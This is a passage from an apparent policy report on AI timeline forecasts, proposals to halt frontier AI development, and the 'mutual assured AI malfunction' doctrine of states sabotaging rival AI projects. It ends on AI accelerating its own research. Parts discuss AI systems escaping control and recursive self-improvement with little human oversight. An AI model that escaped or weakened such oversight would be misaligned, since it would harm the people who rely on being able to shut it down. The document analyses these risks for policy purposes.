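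An occupation is a collection of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. The 2023 survey's date for occupations should therefore be no later than its date for tasks, but it was 69 years later.

AI Impacts, the group that runs the surveys, put the two questions to different participants, so no participant had reason to notice the contradiction. The gap has appeared each time the surveys have asked both questions, which rules out a fluke. It probably arises because the wording changes what people picture. "Every task" suggests a long checklist, and AI has been ticking items off quickly. "Every occupation" brings to mind surgeons, plumbers and teachers, and it is hard to imagine a machine replacing all of them.

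These researchers' answer about AI research, a job they know well, shows the same effect. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, they gave a 25% chance that machines would beat people at every task by the early 2030s. Yet their median estimate of the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was only 5%. AI research is made up of tasks, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. The second figure also matters more to anyone worried about a dangerous system, because AI that can do AI research might build one.

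The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each researcher gave only three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. Analysts fit a curve through each person's points and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. The 2047 date summarises answers that ranged from a few years to several centuries.

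*Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told* emphasizes the later answers. It interprets the surveys as giving a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Quoting only the question about tasks can make the same researchers' forecasts seem half a century earlier.

### The newest figures

The researcher surveys are now mainly of historical interest. The most careful recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers for forecasts every month. It also includes "superforecasters", people who have consistently done well in forecasting tournaments.

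The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts a panel made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as an AI on sale to the public that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all the work in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, while superforecasters expected it by 2047.

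Those dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying by 80% gives the overall chances:

- by 2039, 20%
- by 2050, 40%
- by 2065, 60%

These figures put even odds at about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines median answers to separate questions, but it shows how easily "2050" could be misquoted as the experts' even-odds date. The definition also delays the date, which matters to anyone planning suppression. A dangerous system inside a laboratory wouldn't count because nobody could buy it, and the panel would then need time to agree on what it was.

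Other recent forecasts are far earlier. In a 2025 survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030, though people who seek out such a survey may be unusually excited or alarmed. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slowed down. The expert panel had been asked about a similar level of AI, and its median expert put the chance by 2039 at only about 20%.

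The panel's forecasts predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026, so they may well change, but informed people now disagree by decades about an event that some of them expect next year. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the spread in the panel's forecasts reflects each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half reflects disagreement between experts. Knowing which expert to trust would therefore remove only part of the uncertainty.

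### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1973 the computer scientist Donald Michie asked British and American colleagues when computers would reach human level. Almost all said it would take more than 20 years, and they split roughly evenly between 20, 50 and longer. In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed this and other early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making group. He found that excitement about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, though people often exaggerate how wild the predictions were. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a possibility within the next few decades.

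Muehlhauser also noticed that the typical forecast had moved about a year later with each year that passed. He suggested that people with no real idea choose a date between 10 and 50 years away because predicting an earlier date seems reckless without a clear path to the goal, and predicting a later one seems overconfident that the problem is hard.

Later surveys fit his suggestion well. The date by which respondents gave even odds of machines being able to do every task was 42 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The expert panel answered in 2026 and gave 2050, which was also 24 years away. The questions differ, so the match between the last two is partly a coincidence. But if human-level AI had been 24 years away in 2023, it would have been 21 years away in 2026.

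In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied past AI predictions, drawing on research into what makes experts reliable. Experts do well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI makes one forecast about an event that has never happened, then waits decades for the result, so there is good reason to expect poor forecasts. The study's well-known finding that experts' dates looked much like everyone else's came from a data-handling error and shouldn't be used.

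Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. In 2021, the predicted date for the first truly general AI on the forecasting website Metaculus was 2049. In 2022 it was 2037, and in 2023 it was 2033. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

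The same thing then happened with research mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In 2025 the median expert on the Longitudinal panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or contribute substantially to a solution, by 2040. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem.

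Todd compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as advances they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Forecasters did better on the economy, since most correctly expected little effect so far on growth or jobs.

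Yudkowsky and Soares choose examples in which people underestimated progress, which makes a fast arrival seem more likely than the whole record does. Optimists in the 1960s expected human-level machine intelligence decades too early. The full record supports the modest claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody knows the date more strongly than it supports the impression that forecasters always underestimate progress.

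Some forecasting works. Participants in the AI Futures Project's 2025 survey were about right on that year's AI test scores but underestimated companies' revenue. Todd says his forecasts improved once he accepted that the faster trend since 2024 would continue. Muehlhauser cites a review of old technology forecasts, which found that extrapolating measured trends was usually more accurate than asking experts.

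We can't tell who is right about the decade from who is right about next year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. People can agree on how fast test scores will rise and still disagree about what will happen when the scores reach 100%.

### A date that moved both ways

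The AI Futures Project has tested its own forecasts more openly than most. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicts AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland, one of its authors, expected this to take longer. The model behind the scenario produced a date of December 2028 for an AI that could code better than any human, and he moved his own estimate to 2030 to allow for unnoticed mistakes.

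In August 2026 the group judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's predicted speed. At 75%, they were four months behind the scenario 16 months after its publication. Some predictions had failed outright. The public paid less attention to AI than expected, at least by the survey the group had chosen as its measure, and China hadn't merged its AI companies' projects into one. By then Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI could replace the best human AI researchers before 2029.

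Three months later, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, and all of them expected that milestone in 2027. Even in the fastest of their August forecasts, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance. Their estimate relies on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which METR thinks could be much too high or much too low, so the dates may move again.

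The group was right to revise its forecasts quickly and in public. But a government planning around the August figures would have lost a year or more of preparation time that autumn. This strongly supports MIRI's warning against waiting for a date, and the evidence comes from people who think dates are worth estimating.

### If the danger is far away

Since the date is unknown, it may also be far off. If a dangerous system is 50 years away, a halt now would give up useful technology and put researchers under surveillance decades early. Without a halt, researchers would still have decades to work on alignment, and governments could act later, with better evidence.

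A government that halts now instead of in 2039 gains protection against a dangerous system arriving in between. On the expert panel's figures, the chance of AGI by then is about 20%. This is only a rough proxy for the risk, because not every AGI would be dangerous and a dangerous system might come before AGI. Even *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, which argues for late dates, gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048. Those odds are too high to ignore, but they leave an 80% chance that halting early would prove unnecessary.

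Scher and colleagues answer that stopping too late is the worse mistake, because there may be nobody left to try again, whereas governments that stop too early can start again. They are right about the danger of stopping too late, but they underestimate how hard it could be to start again. The United States or China could use its veto to keep the restrictions in place, perhaps because it was behind and preferred that nobody advance. A government agency that had spent 20 years policing research might not want to give up the job either.

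If nobody knows how much training makes an AI dangerous, nobody can be sure that the treaty's own limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is safe. Scher and colleagues rely on models of that size having done no great harm by 2025. But they also expect better methods to make the same amount of computing more dangerous over time, so they need the research ban to hold back those methods and keep their evidence valid.

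### The people who die during a delay

About 60 million people die each year. In a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, Nick Bostrom argues that if it went well, it might cure diseases and slow ageing, so each year of delay could mean many preventable deaths. For people alive today, he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill them, rather than to Russian roulette. In many of his calculations, the best course is to develop AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, which is almost the opposite of MIRI's advice.

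A simple calculation, not Bostrom's own, shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a halt lasts D years and lowers the chance of human extinction by r. Let s be the share of deaths that a safe superintelligence would have prevented during those years. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the halt saves more lives than it costs if

r × 8 billion > s × 60 million × D

Suppose first that a halt eliminates a 10% risk of extinction, which Scher and colleagues say should be enough to justify one. If superintelligence would have prevented all deaths (s = 1), the halt is worthwhile for up to about 13 years. If it would have prevented one death in ten (s = 0.1), the limit is about 133 years.

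The 10% argument is therefore weaker than it first appears. It easily justifies a long halt if the benefits of superintelligence are moderate, but not a halt of several decades if the benefits are as great as some enthusiasts hope, at least for someone who cares only about people alive now. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on this argument, because they think extinction is close to certain. A halt that lowered the risk by 90 percentage points would be worth about 120 years of delay, even if superintelligence would have ended all death.

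The formula doesn't include the date when the dangerous system would arrive. A halt that freezes progress for 20 years delays superintelligence by 20 years, whether it would have come in 2030 or 2070. A later date matters mainly because researchers would have more time to reduce the risk without a halt, which makes r smaller.

Several considerations make the case for a halt stronger than the formula suggests. Anyone who also gives weight to later generations will accept a very long delay. The treaty would still allow medical AI to develop, so s should cover only the deaths that specialised tools couldn't prevent. Even if superintelligence went well, it might take years to produce treatments and get them to most of the world. However, a halt might fail partway through, and the delay would then have led to deaths while doing little to reduce the risk.

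MIRI acknowledges that delay has drawbacks. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) note that a halt would delay AI's benefits, and Scher and colleagues add that it would sacrifice America's lead and damage industry and financial markets. They think world leaders should weigh those drawbacks for halts of different lengths. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows whether it would be long enough.

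### Building the switch before deciding to use it

Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet want to sign the treaty. Opinion among researchers may be changing. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. But a researcher who wants to slow down for a year may not want a research ban that could last decades.

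Barnett and Scher call MIRI's more modest proposal an Off Switch. Governments would develop the laws, inspection equipment and agreements needed to halt dangerous AI work, without yet committing to a halt. Even someone who expects a long wait for human-level AI could support this as insurance, and anyone who expects it soon would want it urgently. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with measures that build confidence between governments and let each see more of what the others are doing.

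An Off Switch would shorten the time between deciding to stop and stopping, which helps whatever the date turns out to be. But somebody would still have to decide when to use it, which is the problem MIRI wanted to avoid. If warning signs come late or people argue over them, a government with a working switch could still wait too long. To avoid this, MIRI proposes stopping as soon as governments can agree to, before the danger is obvious. Governments would then have to accept the drawbacks of a halt while many of their own experts still say AGI is probably decades away.

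## A rival is close, so states will sabotage or attack

MIRI's draft treaty works only if governments sign it before the danger is obvious. A government that hasn't signed might still act alone once it thinks a rival is about to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that a threatened state would disable its rival's project, and that the threat alone may deter all states from trying to build superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now runs AI at Meta.

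States need far less preparation than de Garis's Terrans, who have to frighten the public and arm a mass movement before their first strike. States already have spies, hackers and missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that intelligence agencies need little excuse to watch foreign AI projects, nor do military cyber units need much to prepare attacks on them, since both do such work even when the stakes are low. States can act now, but they may not yet believe that they need to.

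### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The three authors expect a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, the standoff between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja restate and defend the argument, which has five steps.

1. A state with the world's only superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even neutralise other countries' nuclear forces.
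2. Other states couldn't rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully. They would also be in danger if it lost control of the machine.
3. They can do something about it, because the most advanced projects need large data centres that are hard to hide or protect.
4. They will therefore disable a threatening project before it succeeds, by cyberattack, by sabotage or, at the extreme, by military strike.
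5. Every state can foresee this, so none will dare to dash ahead.

An intelligence recursion, the term Hendrycks and his co-authors use for AI systems doing all the research on their own successors, is the activity most likely to provoke an attack. Today's companies use AI to help human researchers, which doesn't count as a recursion. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and people would have little oversight of the results.

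MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state interferes before its rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur doesn't have to admit responsibility, because repeated failures set a developer back no matter who caused them. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff will hold for some years, until states can replace it with an arrangement they can verify.

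Like de Garis's first strike, such an attack would usually be preventive rather than pre-emptive, and so hard to defend in law. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, so a state that sabotages the project is defending itself. But a company may want the same machine to cure diseases or sell software, and outsiders would have to guess how the company's government planned to use the machine.

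### A prediction and a recommendation

MAIM is both a forecast and a policy, and people who argue about it often confuse the two. Delaney separates them in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Descriptive MAIM is the prediction that the United States won't build superintelligence alone, because of what China threatens or does. Normative MAIM is the claim that the safest likely route is a standoff in which the two countries increase their capabilities slowly and together, each still able to sabotage the other, and that well-meaning people should help bring this about.

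Someone can accept either claim without the other. An American general might expect Chinese sabotage and want to prevent it, while a safety researcher might welcome a standoff but doubt that China would risk one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang defend both claims. They want states to discuss what would provoke them and agree to try mild responses before severe ones. They also want inspections, and they advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival panics. Alongside MAIM, they would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and use AI to strengthen each country's economy and armed forces.

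Whether the policy is wise depends on what would happen without it. Delaney compares three outcomes: a standoff that escalates to nuclear war, a standoff that leads to a long joint slowdown, and an American race that China doesn't interrupt. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose researchers have a 50% chance of solving alignment in a race and an 80% chance during a slowdown, and count nuclear war as a total loss. A person who values a future shared with China as highly as an American-led one should prefer the standoff if its chance of ending in nuclear war is below 37.5%. If that person values the shared future only 70% as highly, the limit falls to about 11%.

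People who agree on every fact about AI may still disagree about MAIM because they feel differently about China. Those who think alignment is nearly hopeless without a long pause will accept a much higher risk of war than those who think a race would probably go well.

### Delaney's three premises

To estimate how likely the prediction is to come true, Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. He adds that Russia may have a stronger motive, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. His estimate has three premises, and the second and third assume that the ones before them hold.

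He gives a 70% chance to the first, that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By this he means that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. The main reason for doubt is that even a superintelligence might fail to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, and a few dozen surviving warheads could deter an attack. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

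The second premise, given a 60% probability, is that China will respond with attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months. Few governments value anything above their own survival, but China would have to fear American retaliation and might expect to catch up without attacking.

The third, again at 60%, is that the United States will back down. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China could make backing down easier by offering to slow down too. But American leaders might refuse to look weak, or they might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

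Multiplying the premises gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The same figures also give the chances of the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but causes no six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States doesn't back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

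The 17% may matter more than the 25%. It covers outcomes ranging from American developers moving to better-protected sites to a world war, and it means that two in five successful Chinese attacks would not make the United States back down.

The table has no row for the outcome Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would like best, in which the threat works and nobody has to attack. Delaney's conclusion covers threats as well as attacks, but his second premise covers only delays caused by attacks. The 25% may therefore be too low an estimate of the chance that the United States holds back.

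The estimate is also fragile because it is a product of guesses. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each premise gives 39%, and subtracting ten gives 15%. The six-month threshold is also low. Six months may be long enough to start negotiations, but Kokotajlo's plan aims for ten years. Delaney treats as a separate question whether a standoff could last for years without some country trying to build superintelligence in secret.

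### Too fast or too slow

Delaney notes that takeoff could be too fast or too slow for the prediction to hold. If it is too fast, China has no time to notice and respond. If it is too slow, China stays close behind and the United States never gets a decisive strategic advantage, so there is nothing worth going to war over.

A simple model, not Delaney's, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the leading country is six months ahead of its rival when its AI systems take over research and multiply the speed of progress. When the rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader's advantage, measured in years of progress at the old speed, is half a year multiplied by the speed-up.

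| Speed-up | Lead when the rival reaches the same point | Time the leader needs for ten years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 10 months | Nearly 6 years |
| 5 | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| 20 | 10 years | 6 months |
| 200 | 100 years | 18 days |

A speed-up of 1.7, the November estimate for Anthropic, gives a lead of ten months, which is hardly a reason for war. The second row is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether a lead of two and a half years would be decisive. In the third row, the rival has a strong motive to attack and some time to do it. At a speed-up of 200, a rival that needs three months to recognise the danger, decide and act would be far too late.

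The model assumes the rival can't steal the leader's work. If spies can copy the leader's latest AI system well into the takeoff, the lead may never grow. But China has fewer advanced chips, so it might fall behind even with identical software.

The length of takeoff is one of the main disputes between MAIM's supporters and MIRI. David Abecassis of MIRI objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. Many published forecasts do fall in that range, but "months" could mean as few as two for the final stage, as in the default forecast of *AI 2040*. A rival would have to spot the recursion well before that stage, and whether it could depends on how much its spies can see inside a laboratory.

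A long wait for human-level machine intelligence gives de Garis's Terrans time to strike, but it tends to make strikes between states unnecessary, because a government that expects decades of slow progress can use that time to catch up.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers that Perry World House commissioned jointly with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long period before AGI, when nobody is sure what the technology can do and states may miscalculate. She therefore thinks faster development could make relations between states more stable. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that unrestrained competition risks disaster.

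Kreps's argument depends on how much more dangerous a sprint would be while it lasted. Twenty years with a 1% risk of war each year add up to a risk of about 18%. A two-year sprint would be safer only if its yearly risk stayed below about 10%. A faster takeoff can also give the laggard a stronger motive to attack, so it is far from clear that the risk would stay that low.

### Why promises fail

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains the failure of promises like a US pledge not to use superintelligence against China. His explanation is well known among political scientists who study preventive war, and *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) cites the paper.

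Suppose two states are arguing over something worth 100. A war today would give each an even chance of winning all of it and would do 20 worth of damage to each, so fighting is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to either side. Both would prefer any split that gives each more than 30.

Now suppose one of them will soon have a superintelligence and could then take everything. It offers the other state 40 forever in return for being left alone. Both would gain from that deal if it lasted, but once the stronger state has its superintelligence, nobody can make it keep its promise. If the weaker state expects to end up with only 10, it does better to fight today for 30. The war happens because nobody can guarantee the deal, even if neither state is greedy or mistaken about the other's strength.

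Delaney suggests that American developers could reassure China by training their AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any successor without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. China would also have to be sure that the training had worked, that nobody could undo it, and that the American military had no other model without the rule.

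A threatened state must also weigh what an attack might set off. Let q be the chance that the rival's project would ruin it, e the chance that an attack would prevent this, and g the chance that the attack would lead to a general war that was just as ruinous. Ignoring smaller costs, an attack makes the state safer only if

q × e > g

If q and e are both 50%, g, the chance of general war, must be below 25%. If an attack would probably just postpone the project, e might be only 20%, and the limit falls to 10%. Against a country that can't retaliate, g is close to zero, well below either limit, which helps explain why the same government might bomb a weak state's laboratory but leave a nuclear power's alone.

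An attacker that waits learns more about q, but e may fall in the meantime because the rival can protect its project or finish it. De Garis's Terrans face the same trade-off.

### Why the leader might attack

Burdette and Demelash of RAND used three scenarios to study how these pressures would apply if technical progress towards AGI continued. They concluded that the probability of war is low, but that a state would be more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks.

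This seems to conflict with Delaney's estimate, but both could be right if states sabotage each other's projects without going to war. His figures imply a 42% chance that China delays American AI by at least six months, but he counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage, either of which might cause the delay without starting a war.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the RAND version at length in his newsletter. As Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, reports, the analysis rests on four variables:

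- how large, fast and lasting a shift in power leaders expect
- how well an attack would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger

These variables suggest why a monopolist might be readier to attack, although this explanation is an inference. A country that already has AGI knows that it works, so the shift in power is no longer speculative. Its new weapons may also make an attack more likely to succeed and retaliation less damaging. A country without AGI has to rely on a forecast and fight a rival that may be about to overtake it.

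In the nearest historical parallel, the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and didn't attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. But the American stockpile was small at first, and a country with superintelligence might expect an easier victory.

The finding matters to anyone who hopes that rivalry between states will stop a dangerous system. A state that attacks to preserve its monopoly already has the technology. Such a war could therefore begin only after the system that opponents fear was running, and it would help the system's owner.

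The risk also depends on what leaders believe. According to the RAND analysis, an attack is most likely if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because officials can't prepare for powerful AI without understanding it, but understanding it may make them more willing to attack.

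RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise, Two Moonshots, that suggests how officials might reason. In the scenario, China had a crash programme to build AGI, and an American company asked the US government for help. Players' responses depended on how much time they thought they had, and those who believed in a first-mover advantage were more aggressive. Players had to judge whether the technical claims on both sides were true, and they argued about exactly how a Chinese success would endanger the United States.

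The players often favoured investment, looser energy regulations and access to government data for the laboratories. People who are told that a rival is close can therefore respond by speeding up their own project. A game can't show what a president would do, but speeding up would bring the dangerous system nearer and leave less time to stop it.

### Whether leaders would fight over science fiction

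The argument so far assumes that leaders take superintelligence seriously. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that they will. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power to stop an apparently harmless activity, especially when cyberattacks might not work. This complacency would lower the risk of war, but it would also make leaders slow to deal with an AI that escaped control.

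Current attitudes mostly support those who doubt that states will attack. Donald Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but he has also said that America is winning, and a leader who thinks that has little reason to attack. Most accounts of Chinese thinking also suggest little reason to attack, Mazarr reports in a RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and they don't expect a moment when China suddenly loses.

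If that is right, Delaney's first premise isn't true yet, and his 70% is a forecast that Chinese leaders will change their minds as AI improves. They could do so quickly. Delaney points out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s, yet within a few decades both superpowers were planning around it.

Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that this restraint might fail if a rival were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A state might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were plainly going through an intelligence explosion. A cautious government that waited for such proof might have only weeks to act on it.

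A war over something else could also make states more willing to attack AI projects. China claims Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and an AI race would raise tensions there. Delaney thinks that once the two countries were fighting over Taiwan, attacks on AI projects would seem less outlandish. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Those attacks weaken the idea that data centres are off limits, though they don't show that a state would start a war to stop AI.

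Leaders who believe in superintelligence may still disagree about what it could do to nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, or build a nearly perfect missile defence. Fearon argues that other states could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, states would have much less reason to launch a preventive attack. But Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear could make a state quick to fire in a crisis.

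### Whether the threat would deter anyone

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* defines deterrence as making an action less attractive by attaching penalties to it. A state announces a red line and threatens to penalize a rival that crosses it. Critics think MAIM's red line and its threat are both inadequate.

The threat of attack may not be enough to make a state stop its AI programme. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so the threat gives it almost no reason to stop. Suppose a programme is worth 100 to the state and an attack has an 80% chance of destroying it. Continuing is then worth 20 on average and stopping is worth nothing, so the state continues.

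The objection is much weaker if the obedient state can keep part of its programme. In the same example, a state allowed to continue slower, safer work worth 40 would do better to accept than to race for 20. Hendrycks and Khoja propose something like this. They would threaten to sabotage especially risky methods, such as a recursion, to give developers a reason to choose others. They add that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down even if nobody attacked.

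Red lines are a bigger problem. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that mutual assured destruction has a clear red line, because everybody can recognise a nuclear attack. But AI improves gradually, so a developer can add chips and automate a little more research each month without giving its rival an obvious moment to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can deter too. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no country has tried to find out exactly what would count. A state could also use early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far. This is a reasonable answer for extreme cases, but people notice a blackout caused by a cyberattack at once, while two governments could honestly disagree about whether a laboratory had started a recursion.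 The government that suffered the sabotage might then see it as unprovoked.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues also argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They added that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could block it, which rewards speed. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for signs of a breakthrough.

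The first of these objections applies to destroying a national AI programme, but Delaney's forecast requires only a six-month delay, which an attacker might achieve with much less. The fear of a hair trigger is harder to answer. Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps and inspections would reduce the danger. They are right that MAIM isn't to blame for the whole problem. But governments that publicly accept sabotage as normal may also use it sooner, and no one has tried such a policy, so we don't know which effect would be larger.

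### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal commitments by the two countries not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would watch foreign progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to damage by dispersing and protecting data centres, improving cybersecurity and planning how to keep essential services running.

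He thinks this because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. Discoveries will still need testing and weapons will still need factories, so no single advance will let one country dominate the rest. He worries more about a series of smaller disasters, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen or an AI system causing harm by itself. Threatening another country's data centres would do little to prevent those.

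Mazarr's plan suits the top row of the speed-up table much better than the third, because a state that expects to be ten years behind by the summer has a much stronger reason to break a promise not to attack than one that is ten months behind. He admits that promises alone won't be enough, and he relies on each side being able to retaliate even after a successful first strike. That would work only as long as a superintelligence couldn't remove that ability, so his plan also depends on Fearon being right about nuclear weapons.

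RAND published a related proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, in April 2026. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to be able to survive the arrival of AGI whatever course it takes. Like Mazarr, they draw on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They would make the AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy doesn't try to win the race or slow it. It also doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, so a government that doubts every forecast in this report could adopt it.

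Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersed and well-protected data centres, because an attack that is unlikely to work is less tempting. This conflicts with MAIM, which requires projects to stay vulnerable so that rivals can threaten them. Delaney says people who prefer a standoff to an American race should favour remote data centres, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should accept security weak enough for rivals to see in. Those who prefer the race should, in Delaney's view, protect the data centres and promise severe retaliation.

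The transition between the two arrangements could be the most dangerous period. A rival that sees new defences going up may conclude that it must attack before they are finished. Partly for this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protection that looks like a drastic escalation. Defences built early, while few leaders believe in superintelligence, would probably cause less alarm than the same defences built during a crisis.

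Protection would also limit who could stop a dangerous system. Defences that help protect a project from a jealous rival also help protect it from a foreign government that has correctly seen that the project's owner is losing control of the system. If the defences worked, only the government and company that built the system could still shut it down, and they would have the most to lose by doing so.

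## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

If AI takes over AI research, it could solve the remaining problems much faster than people would. Rivals would then have more reason to attack each other's projects, and opponents would have less time to organise, than if AI kept improving only as fast as people can improve it.

Whether AI is already speeding up its own development is the main factual point that separates forecasts of years from forecasts of decades. Forecasters who disagree about the date may still agree about how hard human-level machine intelligence is. Suppose it needs another 20 years of research at the 2024 pace. If AI doubles that pace and the pace then stays constant, the wait is 10 years. But if the pace is double in the first year and doubles again every year after that, researchers complete 2 years' work in the first year, 4 in the second, 8 in the third,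 and the remaining 6 in less than five months of the fourth. A forecaster therefore needs to know both whether AI has begun to speed up research and whether the speed-up is growing.

### The part that resists

How much AI speeds up a research project depends mainly on how much of the work it can't do. If a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 of them go 20 times faster, those 80 hours shrink to 4. The other 20 hours don't change, so the project takes 24 hours and goes about 4.2 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only 5 times faster. If AI instead stayed at the same speed but could handle 90 of the 100 hours, the project would go almost 7 times faster.

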